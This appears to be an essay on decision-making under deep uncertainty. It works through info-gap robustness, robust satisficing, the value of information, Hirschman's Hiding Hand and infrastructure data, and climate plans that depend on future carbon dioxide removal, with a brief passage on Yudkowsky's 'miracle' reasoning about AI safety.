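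Harp and Vesselinov's formula for robustness divides the gap between the legal limit on contamination and the predicted level by a measure of how strongly errors in the estimated flow affect the water at the testing point. The result is how far the actual flow could depart from the estimate before the site's managers broke the law. Removing more soil lowers the predicted level and so widens the gap. For opportuneness, Harp and Vesselinov use a stricter health standard that the managers would like to meet but don't have to.

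The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich has criticised info-gap theory for years. He argues that if planners have no idea how wrong their estimate is, it makes little sense to start there and search outwards only until a plan first fails. The estimate may be far from the true value, in which case planners can't learn from the analysis how the plans would perform near that value. He also argues that the theory is a form of maximin applied to a neighbourhood of the estimate.

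Ben-Haim replies that the analysis isn't confined to a neighbourhood, because α has no upper limit. He also denies that it is maximin, because maximin requires a worst case and, with α unlimited, an info-gap analyst does not claim to know one. The analyst works out how much error each plan can tolerate, and the decision-maker judges whether that is enough.

The reply is correct about the definition but does not remove the problem. Suppose one pump design works when the water pressure is between 0.7 and 1.3 times the estimate, and another works between 0.8 and 5 times the estimate. Their robustness is 30% and 20%, so info-gap theory favours the first. An engineer who trusts the estimate to within 25% should also choose the first. But an engineer who thinks the pressure could easily be three times the estimate should choose the second, and the robustness figures alone give no reason to do so.

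The flood schemes don't have this problem, because both do better whenever *x* is higher. If the town needs 20, the modest scheme succeeds at every value of *x* where the ambitious one does, and also between 0.75 and 0.8. It is therefore at least as likely to succeed whatever the probabilities are, even if the estimate is worthless. Sniedovich's criticism is serious when a plan can fail because an unknown is either too high or too low, or when several unknowns interact.

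### Is it rational to aim for good enough?

Robust decision making and info-gap theory often go together with *robust satisficing*, the rule of choosing the plan that does acceptably well over the widest range of futures. The economist Herbert Simon's word *satisfice* means to settle for a result that is good enough. In *Tough Enough?* (2022), the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad raise two challenges to the rule.

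The rule may depend on hidden probabilities. Success in 81% of futures sounds better than success in 58% because it sounds more likely, but under deep uncertainty planners don't know how likely each future is. The Colorado study shows how hard it is to avoid judging likelihood. Its analysts did not claim to know the probability of any flow, but they left out very wet sequences because they found them hard to believe. No such judgement is needed when one plan succeeds in every future where its rival does, as with the modest flood scheme. In most real comparisons, though, each plan succeeds in some futures where the other fails, so a planner who counts futures is giving each one a weight.

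Their other challenge is to the satisficing part. Someone who cares about robustness could still prefer better results to acceptable ones, so the rule needs a justification for ignoring the difference. In the pump example, robust satisficing favours the modest scheme if the town needs 20. The modest scheme helps only if *x* is between 0.75 and 0.8, where the ambitious scheme would fall short of 20 by at most 5. With the modest scheme, the town gets 10 less than it would with the ambitious one if *x* is 1, and 40 less if *x* is 1.5.

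The choice makes sense if falling just below 20 would be disastrous, for example because the national government will close a town that doesn't keep enough homes dry. If the council simply picked the number 20, reaching it is a poor reason to give up so much. Mogensen and Thorstad consider justifications for the rule, including an analogy with voting in which each future counts as a voter. The analogy has some appeal when nobody can say which futures deserve more weight, but the result still depends on who chose the futures to include.

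Robust satisficing is therefore best used to shorten a list of plans. It can eliminate those that need implausible luck, such as rules for the Colorado River that will probably fail unless its flow rises more than 60% above its recent average. Choosing among the remaining plans usually requires judging which futures are more likely and how much it is worth to do better than "enough".

### What a test is worth

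These methods measure how much a plan depends on luck, but sometimes a planner can pay to find out whether the conditions it needs are present. In the original barrier example, a perfect test was worth up to 24 when the ground was 40% likely to be sound. At 50%, the town would build the barrier without a test, for an expected utility of 50. A perfect test would raise the expected utility to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70, so it is worth up to 20.

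The test has value only when its result changes the decision. A town that would otherwise build gains L (40) if the test finds unsound ground, and a town that would otherwise raise its houses gains G (60) if the test finds sound ground.

| Probability of sound ground | Choice without a test | Value of a perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Houses | 6 |
| 0.3 | Houses | 18 |
| 0.4 | Either | 24 |
| 0.5 | Barrier | 20 |
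| 0.6 | Barrier | 16 |
| 0.9 | Barrier | 4 |

A test is worth most at the break-even probability, where the council finds the decision hardest. If one survey gives a probability of 0.3 and another gives 0.6, the council would build based on one but not the other. A perfect test costing 10 would be worth more than it costs at any probability between about 0.17 and 0.75, so the council can order it without deciding which survey to believe.

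Errors quickly reduce the test's value. Suppose the ground is 50% likely to be sound and the test is wrong one time in five on either kind of ground. A good result raises the probability to 0.8 and a bad one lowers it to 0.2, so the council still follows the result, but its expected utility is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60. The test is worth 10, half as much as a perfect one. If the test is wrong two times in five, a bad result lowers the probability only to 0.4, which gives the council no reason to give up the barrier. The test is then worth nothing, even though it provides information about the ground.

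Some unknowns are hard to test. The Bureau of Reclamation began investing heavily in better predictions of the Colorado River's flow in 2004 but reports only limited improvement since. This is one reason it now looks for rules that can work across a wide range of flows.

### When to split resources

A council that can't test the ground might spend half its money on the barrier and half on the houses. Whether this is wise depends mainly on how much half the money buys. Suppose the ground is 50% likely to be sound and the benefits of the two schemes can be added together.

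| What half the money buys | Half-sized barrier, if the ground is sound | Half of the house-raising | Expected utility of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the benefit | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| 70% of the benefit | 70 | 28 | 63 |
| Very little | 20 | 5 | 15 |

Spending the whole budget on the barrier gives 50, and spending it all on the houses gives 40. If half the money buys half the benefit, splitting gives the average of the two, which is worse than the barrier alone. With diminishing returns, as in the second row, the first half of the budget provides most of the benefit in each scheme, so splitting is clearly better. In the last row, splitting leaves the town worse off than either scheme alone would, because half a barrier is too low to stop most floods and half-raised houses still flood.

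Caution can justify splitting the money even when there are no diminishing returns. Suppose again that the numbers count dry homes, that half the money buys half the benefit, and that the town's utility is the square root of the number of dry homes. Splitting leaves 70 homes dry on sound ground and 20 on unsound ground, for an expected utility of 6.42. Spending everything on the houses gives 6.32, and spending everything on the barrier gives 5. Ambiguity aversion can have the same effect, as in the earlier example of the half-sized barrier and drainage scheme.

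Gutfraind cites a finding that investors who divided their money evenly among assets did better than those who used limited data to estimate how each would perform. This is good evidence that a poor estimate can be worse than none. It is weaker evidence for dividing a flood budget, because a few shares earn the same rate of return as many, while part of a flood barrier gives a town little protection.

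Trying an unlikely strategy on a small scale can also be worthwhile for the information it provides. Suppose a hundred towns stand on the same clay, and there is a 30% chance that it is sound under all of them and a 70% chance that it is sound under none. In any one town, the barrier is the worse choice, with an expected utility of 30 against 40 for raising the houses. But if one town builds a barrier first and the others can wait to see whether it holds, the trial lowers that town's expected utility by 10 and gives each of the other 99 a 30% chance of gaining 60, for a total expected gain of 1,782. If all the towns have to choose this year, none can use the result of a trial, and the government should raise the houses in all hundred.

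## Preparing for favourable surprises that nobody can name

A town that knows what it is hoping for can test its ground, or wait to see whether another town's barrier holds. If every plan on its list looks hopeless, it may still hope for something that isn't on the list, such as a future invention that holds back water cheaply. It can't test for that or look up the odds, but it may be able to prepare for it.

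### Surprising developments and model violations

Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins a million dollars has had a *surprising development*, because their model of how lotteries work gave a win a tiny probability. They could have calculated that probability from the number of tickets. Someone who wins without buying a ticket has seen a *model violation*, because their model gave that outcome a probability of zero. The only useful question then is how likely the model is to be wrong.

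The standard model of lotteries is so well tested that nobody should plan to win without a ticket. Models of how a new technology will develop, or of what a government will do in a crisis, are much weaker. A forecast that rests on 20 independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. Some errors make the planner's position look worse than it is and others make it look better, so a planner with a weak model should expect both kinds.

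The opportuneness figure from info-gap theory measures how much luck a plan needs in a quantity the planner has already named, so it does not help with favourable surprises that nobody can name.

### Yudkowsky's unknown miracle

In September 2021, Yudkowsky took questions from a group of mostly anonymous invitees in an online chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He thought making advanced AI safe was too difficult for the time available, so he saw no way for humanity to survive it through hard work alone. The remaining hope was a "miracle", or "positive model violation", meaning some fact that contradicted part of his background model, though he couldn't say which part.

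Yudkowsky advised doing whatever would improve matters slightly even without a miracle, because people would then be better placed to use one. His main example was the ability to run sizeable machine-learning projects with trustworthy staff who would keep the results secret. He had a few ideas to try in such a project, though he called them stupid. The stronger reason for building this ability was that people would plausibly need it in any world where a miracle occurred. He expected turning a miracle into a working solution to take time. If researchers started keeping secrets only in the last months, their rivals would already have almost everything they needed.

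He used the same reasoning against a campaign to make the public afraid of AI research. The campaign might gain three months or two years, but afterwards it might be impossible to run the project that could take advantage of a miracle. A participant replied that this might happen but was far from certain. A planner can therefore weigh some effects on unknown outs without knowing what those outs are, which partly answers the earlier worry that people who play to the outs they know will ruin the ones they don't.

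### What a general asset is worth

Suppose the town can prepare in one of two ways. It can buy parts for a new pump that has a 5% chance of reaching the market in time, and which would be useless for anything else. Or it can keep a reserve of money and a trained engineering team, which it could use in 15 different openings, each with a 1% chance of arising. If the openings are independent, the chance of at least one is

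1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 0.14

The general asset therefore has a 14% chance of being useful, compared with 5% for the pump parts, even though each of its openings is much less likely than the pump. Six such openings would be enough to give it a higher chance than the pump parts.

This result depends heavily on the openings being independent. Suppose instead that all 15 can arise only if the engineers are wrong about the same fact. There is a 2% chance that they are wrong, and each opening then has a 50% chance of arising. Each opening is still 1% likely, but the chance of getting at least one falls to about 2%. Yudkowsky's miracles might well be linked like this, since several could depend on the same mistake in his model.

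The asset also has to let its owner use an opening they would otherwise miss. Specialised equipment usually does its one job better than a general asset would. If the pump parts would work 90% of the time and the general asset only 30% of the time in each opening, their overall chances of success are 4.5% and 4.4%, so the general asset no longer has an advantage.

The town must then compare the expected gain from the reserve with the loss from keeping it. Suppose keeping the reserve means raising fewer houses, a loss of 5 to the town, and using it in an opening would add 60. The reserve is worth keeping if the chance of using it successfully is above 5/60, or 8.3%. At 14%, the expected gain is 8.4, so the town should keep it. The pump parts, with the same loss and benefit, would have an expected gain of only 3, which is less than the loss.

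Reserves also tend to disappear. If there is a 5% chance each year that a new council will spend the money on something else, the reserve has a 60% chance of lasting ten years. If the opening comes after ten years, this lowers the reserve's value from 8.4 to about 5, which only just covers the cost. Someone also has to recognise the opening when it comes, which may be difficult if nobody knew what to look for.

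The figure of 15 is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody can count openings they can't name. A planner can more easily judge what these openings would have in common. Most ways of rescuing a town from floods would need money, engineers and the residents' trust, so the planner has a reason to build these up even without an exact count.

### Flexibility and option value

Economists and decision analysts have studied an easier version of the problem, in which the planner knows what might change but not whether it will. Chávez and Shachter (1995), in *Decision Flexibility*, trace the idea to the economist George Stigler, who in 1939 compared two factories. One has lower costs at its ideal level of output, but its costs rise steeply at any other level. The other costs slightly more to run at that level but less across a wide range of other levels, so an owner who can't predict demand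 may prefer it.

Expected utility theory already accounts for this kind of flexibility. Chávez and Shachter define an act's *brittleness* as how far it falls short, on average, of the best act for the true state. They prove that the least brittle act always has the highest expected utility. For example, if the ground is 50% likely to be sound, the barrier falls short by 20 on average and the houses by 30, and the barrier also has the higher expected utility.

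The ability to change course later needs a separate calculation. Chávez and Shachter use a host who must decide where to hold a party.

| | Sun | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors | $100 | $0 |
| Porch | $90 | $20 |
| Indoors | $40 | $50 |

With a 70% chance of sun, committing to an outdoor party is worth $70. The host could instead provisionally choose the porch, wait for a forecast that costs $1 and is right 90% of the time, then pay $5 to move everything outdoors or indoors. This plan is worth about $73. The extra $3 is the *option value*, or what the host gains from being able to decide later. If moving cost more than about $8, the host would do better committing to the outdoor party.

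The host knows that the uncertainty is about the weather, which Chávez and Shachter contrast with uncertainty that nobody has put into words. They imagine a clairvoyant, who can answer only well-defined questions such as whether it will rain, and a psychic, who can also answer "Will anything strange happen?" No analysis can include what only the psychic knows. Chávez and Shachter hope instead that an option's performance across many named changes will suggest how it would cope with unnamed ones.

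To get such a clue, they work out how much each location falls short of the best choice, averaged over every probability of sun from 0 to 100%. The average shortfall is about $7 for the porch, $12 for outdoors and $17 for indoors. (The paper gives $12.74 for outdoors, but the formula gives $12.29.) The porch is the most flexible, although a host who was sure of an 80% chance of sun would give up $4 on average by choosing it. This is only weak evidence about other kinds of surprise, because a porch protects a party from changes in the weather but not from a neighbour's complaint about the noise.

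### Possibilities missing from the decision table

Decision theorists can represent unnamed possibilities with a *catch-all hypothesis*, an extra column headed "something else". The first section raised the problem of filling in that column's cells, but a choice between two acts requires only the difference between their cells. If the council expects an unnamed possibility to affect the barrier and the houses equally, it can ignore the column when choosing between them. It still has to consider the column when deciding whether to keep a reserve, because all of the reserve's benefit comes from unnamed possibilities.

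Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, offer a rule for changing beliefs when "something else" turns into a definite possibility. It reverses ordinary updating, in which an agent removes the states that the evidence has ruled out and scales up the probabilities of the rest in proportion. An agent who discovers new states instead makes room for them by scaling down the probabilities of the old ones in proportion, so the relative likelihoods of the original events stay the same. The agent's attitudes to risk also stay the same.

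Suppose the council thinks the ground is 40% likely to be sound and 60% likely to be soft clay. It then learns of a third possibility, a soluble rock that would hold for some years and then give way, and considers this 10% likely. The other two probabilities fall to 36% and 54%, which keeps their ratio at two to three. The council has to arrive at the 10% some other way, because the rule fixes only the ratio between the first two.

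Keeping the ratio isn't always reasonable. If the council discovered the third possibility in an old survey that also reported soft clay nearby, clay should become more likely relative to sound ground. A discovery can also show that the old model was wrong, as a model violation does. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended the theory so that a discovery can eliminate states the agent had thought possible.

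These rules apply after the discovery, but someone deciding whether to build a reserve has to choose before it. Karni and Vierø (2014) describe an agent who expects to learn of consequences they can't currently imagine. The agent has a belief about how likely this is and assigns a utility to the unknown consequences, which may not exist. Both the belief and the utility are supposed to be inferable from the agent's choices. A council that pays for a reserve with no named use therefore reveals something about its expectations, but this doesn't show whether another council should do the same.

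Experience can provide some guidance. Steele and Stefánsson observe that new possibilities always take an agent by surprise, but that people apparently learn to tell which situations are likely to produce them. A council can't list what it has failed to think of, but if five of its last ten building projects ran into something nobody had considered, it can estimate that the next one has about an even chance of doing so. It can also count how many of those surprises were welcome.

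### Whether good and bad surprises cancel out

Without such a record, a planner might leave out both good and bad unknown surprises on the assumption that they are equally likely, even though equally likely surprises can have unequal effects.

Suppose the flood plan has ten parts and needs all of them. Each has a 5% chance of a bad surprise that stops it working and a 5% chance of a good one that makes it work twice as well. The chance of avoiding every bad surprise is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The good surprises do little to make up for this, because a pump with double the capacity is no use if the gate won't close. The more parts a plan needs, the more surprises hurt it, even when the good and bad ones are equally likely and equally large.

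The effect reverses if the town has ten separate schemes and needs only one to work. Suppose all ten would fail as things stand, but each has a 5% chance of a good surprise that would make it work. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, and bad surprises do no harm to schemes that were going to fail anyway. Someone hoping for an unnamed surprise should therefore prefer several independent attempts to one long chain of steps.

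The effect of allowing for model error also depends on how likely the plan already seems to succeed. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the planner's model is badly wrong, and that in this case the plan has a 10% chance of success. If the chance of success under the model is 90%, allowing for error lowers it to 74%. If it is 2%, allowing for error raises it to 3.6%. Yudkowsky was in the second position, where the chance of success was already so low that a model error could barely reduce it. His reasoning would be a poor guide for someone whose plan already looks sound. Even in his position, the improvement is small unless the chance of success under a wrong model is fairly high, and he had no obvious way to estimate that.

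### Hirschman's Hiding Hand

The development economist Albert Hirschman was much more hopeful about surprises. In *The principle of the hiding hand* (Hirschman, 1967) and a book of the same year, he drew on a study of 11 projects financed by the World Bank. His best-known case was a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh. Its planners relied on nearby bamboo forests for pulp, but soon after the mill opened, 85% of the bamboo flowered and died. The managers imported pulp, collected bamboo from other parts of the country, used timber and looked for faster-growing species. Hirschman thought the planners would probably never have built the mill if they had known about the bamboo.

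Hirschman concluded that people underestimate both a project's difficulties and their own creativity in dealing with them. Flyvbjerg's *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* quotes him as saying that these "two offsetting underestimates" trick people into attempting things they can do but would otherwise not dare to try. He called this the *Hiding Hand*, because the difficulties stay hidden until it is too late to turn back. He warned that trouble doesn't always produce a creative response, but he also wrote that people "typically" take on new tasks this way.

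If Hirschman was right, planners can rely on favourable surprises without preparing for them. But eleven projects are too few to show this, and some that he counted as successes, including the paper mill, failed soon afterwards.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested Hirschman's idea on data from 2,062 large infrastructure projects in 104 countries. For each project, they divided actual construction cost by estimated cost, and actual use (normally in the first year) by estimated use. They reasoned that if Hirschman was right, the ratio for use should usually be higher than the ratio for cost.

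| Type of project | Actual cost ÷ estimate | Actual use ÷ estimate | Projects where use has the higher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 0.89 | 18% |
| Rail | 1.40 | 0.66 | 17% |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 0.96 | 38% |
| Roads | 1.24 | 0.96 | 25% |
| All eight types | 1.39 | 0.90 | 22% |

On average, costs were 39% higher than estimated and use was 10% lower. Some projects do follow Hirschman's pattern, such as Denmark's Great Belt bridge, which cost 45% more than planned but attracted 90% more use. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein classify 22% of projects as cases of this benevolent Hiding Hand and the other 78% as cases of a malevolent one, in which planners are too optimistic about both costs and benefits.

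Those two percentages are based on only 327 of the 2,062 projects, because Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had cost data for 1,603 and data on use for 786, but both for only 327. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) nevertheless attributes a rounded 80% to all 2,062.

The labels are also too broad. A project that met both of its estimates exactly would count as malevolent, because its ratio for use wasn't higher than its ratio for cost. So would a project that was expected to cost 100 and bring benefits of 200, but cost 140 and brought 240. Its costs rose by 40% and its benefits by only 20%, yet its net benefit was 100, as expected. The figure of 78% therefore overstates how often bad surprises outweighed good ones. The averages are more convincing, because they show that use typically fell short of the estimate.

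### Disputes over what the test measures

Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, objects that the test of Hirschman's idea leaves out a project's lifetime benefits, its unintended effects and the problem-solving that Hirschman cared about most. Room (2018), in *The Hiding Hand*, accepts that Hirschman argued his case poorly but thinks much of his approach holds up when read alongside his other work. Lepenies (2018), in *Statistical Tests as a Hindrance to Understanding*, criticises the use of large-sample statistics to judge a qualitative idea.

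Flyvbjerg and Sunstein had anticipated part of this, reporting that projects with low use in their first year tend to have low use later. Flyvbjerg also cites a review of transport projects which found that wider effects, where they exist at all, typically add 10–20% to the benefits. Adding 20% to the average project's benefits would raise its benefit ratio from 0.90 to 1.08, still well below the cost ratio of 1.39. This is a good reply for roads and railways but a weaker one for the projects Hirschman studied in poor countries, where a dam or a mill might change a region in ways that a transport study would miss.

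Ika also offered rival data from a survey in which World Bank supervisors rated 161 projects. The Hiding Hand appeared in 13% of them, and only 3% had both cost overruns and failure. Flyvbjerg objects that the supervisors were recalling their own projects, and that Ika counted scores of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success. With that split, random answers would make 57% of projects successful. Both objections are serious, and even if the figures are accurate, 13% is too small a share to call the Hiding Hand typical.

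The most useful reply is *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, by Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins. They studied 43 dams and estimated each dam's benefits over 40 years as the cost of generating the same electricity from fossil fuels.

| | Benefits exceeded costs | Costs exceeded benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly within budget | 18 dams | 2 dams |
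| Over budget | 14 dams | 9 dams |

The study counts 14 dams (33%) as cases of the Hiding Hand and nine (21%) as cases of its malevolent twin. These figures may overstate how often good surprises occur, because a dam whose planners expected a large surplus can go over budget and still be worthwhile without one. In the study's tables, only nine of the 14 delivered benefits more than 10% above the forecast, and benefits rose by a larger proportion than costs in only seven. Some of the extra benefit may also have come from higher fuel prices, which make a dam more valuable without any creativity from its managers.

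The study does weaken the case against Hirschman in one respect. In at least 16 of all 43 dams (37%), benefits exceeded their forecast by more than costs did, compared with 18% of the dams in Flyvbjerg and Sunstein's data. Measuring benefits over a dam's lifetime instead of its first year may explain part of the gap, though the two samples also contain different dams. The verdict on a project can also depend on the point of view. *Exploring and Advancing the Fifth Hand Principle of Project Behavior* (2025) describes a Danish tax project that succeeded from one perspective and failed from another.

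None of the three datasets supports the claim that favourable surprises usually rescue a project. Planners can allow for surprises without naming them by using the average differences between forecasts and results. In the 327 projects with complete data, costs averaged 1.53 times the estimate and use averaged 0.89 times the estimate. To break even after average surprises, a similar new project would therefore need forecast benefits of about 1.7 times its forecast costs. A council planning an ordinary road or dam can make this correction, but planners counting on something that nobody has built before have no record from which to calculate it.

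## Climate plans that count on future carbon removal

Most plans for limiting global warming rely on *carbon dioxide removal*, which nobody has carried out at the necessary scale. It means taking carbon dioxide (CO₂) out of the air and storing it, for example in forests, soils or rock. *Conventional* removal, mostly planting and managing forests, is well established. *Novel* methods include burning plants for energy and burying the CO₂, and filtering CO₂ from the air with chemicals. The plans depend on the favourable condition that removal will grow to many billions of tonnes a year, in time and at a bearable cost.

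### How later removal allows more emissions now

Warming depends mainly on how much CO₂ the world emits in total, so scientists can turn a temperature limit into a *carbon budget*, the amount that the world can still emit. Anderson and Peters (2016) put the budget for a likely chance of staying below 2°C at between 600 and 1,200 billion tonnes. Emissions were then about 40 billion tonnes a year. If the budget is 800 billion tonnes and people later remove 600 billion, the world can emit 1,400 billion, which is 35 years of emissions at the 2016 rate instead of 20. The temperature may pass the limit for some decades before removal brings it back down, which is called *overshoot*.

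Researchers produce these scenarios with *integrated assessment models*, computer models of the economy, energy, land use and climate that usually calculate the cheapest way to meet a limit. As Anderson and Peters explain, the models often treat future technologies as perfectly known and give less weight to future costs. Suppose cutting a tonne of emissions today costs $100 and removing a tonne in 50 years will cost $300. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the $300 counts as only $26 today, so the cheapest plan is to emit the tonne now and remove it later. At 2%, it counts as $111, so cutting the tonne now is cheaper.

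This calculation treats removal as certain. Suppose instead that it might fail, and that the extra tonne would then do $300 of harm in today's money. At the 5% rate, relying on removal gains $74 if it works and loses $200 if it fails, so the probability that it works must be at least 200/274, or 0.73, to break even. If the harm is $1,000, the probability must be at least 0.92. Modellers who assume that removal will work don't have to check whether its probability is that high.

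### How much removal the scenarios include

The Paris Agreement of 2015 commits governments to holding warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. According to *Evaluating carbon removal*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations, estimated in its Sixth Assessment Report that the world might need to remove as much as 15 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year after mid-century. In *Paris-consistent CDR scenarios*, Gidden, Portugal-Pereira and colleagues (2026) count 540 scenarios in that report's database that meet the Paris goal, 96% of which use bioenergy with carbon capture.

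Many of those scenarios assumed that deep emissions cuts would begin in 2020, which did not happen. Gidden and colleagues therefore asked eight global modelling teams for new ones. In one set, every country starts cutting emissions as fast as is feasible, while in another, countries first keep to their current targets for ten years. In both sets, warming passes 1.5°C in the early 2030s and returns to that level by 2100. The table gives the medians for each set, with the totals and the years above 1.5°C taken from *The CDR gap* (Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026).

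| | Fastest cuts now | Fastest cuts after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Removal in 2035 (billion tonnes) | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| Removal in 2050 (billion tonnes) | 8.8 | 7.0 |
| Removal in 2100 (billion tonnes) | 15.3 | 23.6 |
| Total removal, 2023–2100 (billion tonnes) | 841 | 1,005 |
| Total novel removal, 2023–2100 (billion tonnes) | 380 | 577 |
| Years above 1.5°C | 55 | 68 |

The delay also raises peak warming by about 0.15°C. All the extra removal comes from novel methods, because there is no land left for more forests. In the faster scenarios, most of the effort still comes from cutting emissions, and removal accounts for only about 16% of it up to *net zero*, the point at which removals balance the remaining emissions. The scenarios depend heavily on removal after that, when it has to bring the temperature back down.

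The world currently removes about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, equal to 5% of its CO₂ emissions. *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) attributes 99.9% of this to conventional methods. Novel methods remove about 2 million tonnes and have been growing by 40% a year. To match the faster scenarios, they would have to roughly double every year to reach 70 million tonnes by 2030, then grow by about 22% a year to reach 3.5 billion by 2050. The next few years are therefore the hardest. Existing projects and those under construction would provide 8.4 million tonnes in 2030, and developers have recently built only a fifth of the capacity they planned.

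The need for removal could also be larger than the scenarios suggest. They aim for an even chance of returning to 1.5°C, so more removal would be needed if the climate responds more strongly than expected. Lamb and colleagues cite estimates that guarding against this could take several hundred billion tonnes more. Schleussner and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, make a similar argument about need and add that weak policy support, unproven technology and public opposition could limit the supply of removal. Even if removal succeeds, some effects of overshoot may be permanent on human timescales.

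### Gamble or life-preserver

Anderson and Peters call carbon removal "an unjust and high-stakes gamble", not an insurance policy. Insurance pays out when things go badly, but removal that a plan relies on helps only if the technology works. When they wrote, bioenergy with carbon capture dominated the scenarios, but only one large demonstration plant existed. The crops in those scenarios typically needed one to two times the area of India. If removal succeeded, they argued, weaker emission cuts in the meantime would cause only a small, temporary overshoot. If it failed, temperatures could rise rapidly, as on the path to 4°C that people had feared before the Paris Agreement.

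"The Trouble with Negative Emissions" (Anderson and Peters, 2016) supports research into carbon removal and possibly its deployment, but argues that governments should plan their emission cuts on the premise that removal will not work at scale.

The following month, the engineer Klaus Lackner and 45 co-signatories replied in the same journal, *Science*. They argued that the carbon budget was so small that the world would need every available method, and that Anderson and Peters had given no evidence that faith in removal was delaying other action. They compared removal to a life-preserver, which is worth throwing to a drowning person even if it might not save them. Geoengineering Monitor (2016) reprinted the letter with a response, in which Anderson and Peters compared relying on removal to letting someone jump into a torrent because a technology that does not yet exist might save them.

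The two images describe different decisions. Developing removal is worthwhile if the world has already emitted too much, just as throwing a life-preserver is right if someone is already in the water, but this doesn't justify emitting more today. Governments are hedging if they add removal to the cuts they would have made anyway, and relying on it if they cut less because they expect it. Both sides supported developing removal but disagreed about whether doing so leads governments to cut less.

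The case for needing removal has grown stronger in the decade since then. In the University of Manchester's *A reliance on negative emissions technologies is locking in carbon addiction*, Anderson said that holding warming to 1.5°C without removal would require the global economy to stop emitting carbon within a decade. That decade is over, and emissions have kept growing. The 2025 *Review of Economics and Policies of Carbon Dioxide Removal* notes that recent IPCC reports call removal "unavoidable" for reaching net zero.

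Governments have to consider what happens if carbon removal fails, because plans that all miss 1.5°C can still differ greatly in how much damage they allow. Warming of 1.8°C, for example, does less harm than 2°C. If returning to 1.5°C were all that mattered, governments could plan as if removal would arrive, because every plan would fail equally without it.

### Planning cuts before knowing whether removal works

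Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021), in *The policy implications of an uncertain carbon dioxide removal potential*, asked experts how much removal was feasible from forests, bioenergy and air capture. They put the uncertainty in the experts' answers into an integrated assessment model using *stochastic optimisation*, which finds the best action to take now without knowing which of several possible futures will happen. When uncertainty about removal was high, modelled emissions in 2030 were 10 billion tonnes of CO₂-equivalent lower than in scenarios that ignored the uncertainty.

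The same researchers describe a second study in Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall ‘twice as fast’ in case negative emissions fail* (2021). Under the study's stricter warming limit, 1.75°C, CO₂ emissions in the model fell by 30% over the 2020s if removal was certain to arrive. They fell by about 70% if removal was unavailable, and also if it had a 10% chance of failing. On these figures, even a 90% chance of success does not justify the slower path. Uncertainty about removal had less effect on emissions cuts under a 2°C limit, and more when the modelled policymakers were averse to risk.

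This result supports the rule that Anderson and Peters proposed. Assuming that a technology will fail is normally as much of a mistake as assuming that it will succeed, but here a government that assumes failure makes nearly the same cuts as one that thinks success is 90% likely. The result depends on how bad it is to miss the limit. A government that would tolerate a slightly higher temperature would need a smaller hedge.

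Hedging against the failure of carbon removal is demanding. The path without removal required the world to install 1,000 gigawatts of renewable power a year by the mid-2020s, four times the 2020 rate, and to cut back sharply on activities such as flying. Governments did not make these cuts, and it is now too late to make them on the model's schedule. The delay has made the alternatives to removal worse, which lowers the break-even probability for relying on removal but does not make removal more likely to work.

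Bindl, Edwards and Cui (2025), in *Risks of relying on uncertain carbon dioxide removal in climate policy*, examine what happens when governments plan for more or less carbon removal than they eventually get. Their model has two stages, so planners can revise their expectations. According to Climate Action Lab's *Mattie and Morgan's research highlights the risks*, governments and industries do best by keeping expectations low at first while investing early in new methods and cutting emissions ambitiously.

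A government that follows this advice and announces it isn't counting on removal could discourage investment, because companies will build removal plants only if they expect customers. Edwards and colleagues want policies that create strong expectations of demand by 2030. The government could avoid discouraging investment by promising to buy removal without letting those purchases replace any of its emission cuts. *Deployment expectations of multi-gigatonne scale carbon removal could have adverse impacts* recommends separate objectives for cuts and removal, also to stop one from replacing the other.

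### Whether expecting removal weakens present effort

*Mitigation deterrence* is the idea that the prospect of removal leads people to cut emissions less. In their response to Lackner, Anderson and Peters point out that scenarios with removal burn considerably more fossil fuel than scenarios without it. Carbon Brief reports the same pattern, and describes a scenario in which policymakers always expect removal within ten years but it never arrives. The world then exceeds its carbon budget by more than 400 billion tonnes, which adds about 0.3°C of warming. That extra warming is serious but much smaller than the difference between 2°C and 4°C, so reaching 4°C seems to require a wider failure to cut emissions as well as a failure of removal.

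These results come from modelling what happens when removal can replace cuts, so they don't show that governments have behaved this way. Anderson and Peters themselves say that few policymakers understood how much removal the scenarios contained, and that climate policy discussions hardly mentioned it. A policymaker who hasn't heard of removal can't put off cuts because of it, but might still be influenced indirectly if advisers provide emission targets from scenarios that include it.

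Lamb and colleagues estimate that governments have pledged 3.6 billion tonnes of removal a year by 2050, compared with 8.8 billion in the faster scenarios. Only about a third of countries mention novel methods in their mid-century strategies. Most governments are therefore not openly planning to make up for weak climate policy with vast amounts of removal. But they rarely say how much of a net-zero target they will meet by cutting emissions, so it is hard to tell how far they rely on removal.

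Lackner and his co-signatories prefer a simpler explanation for the delay, *free riding*, in which each country leaves the costly work to others. They also suggest removal may be less prone to it than other measures because removal requires money but no change in behaviour. One of the signatories, the economist Scott Barrett, had already studied free riding in a laboratory game.

### Groups facing a catastrophic threshold

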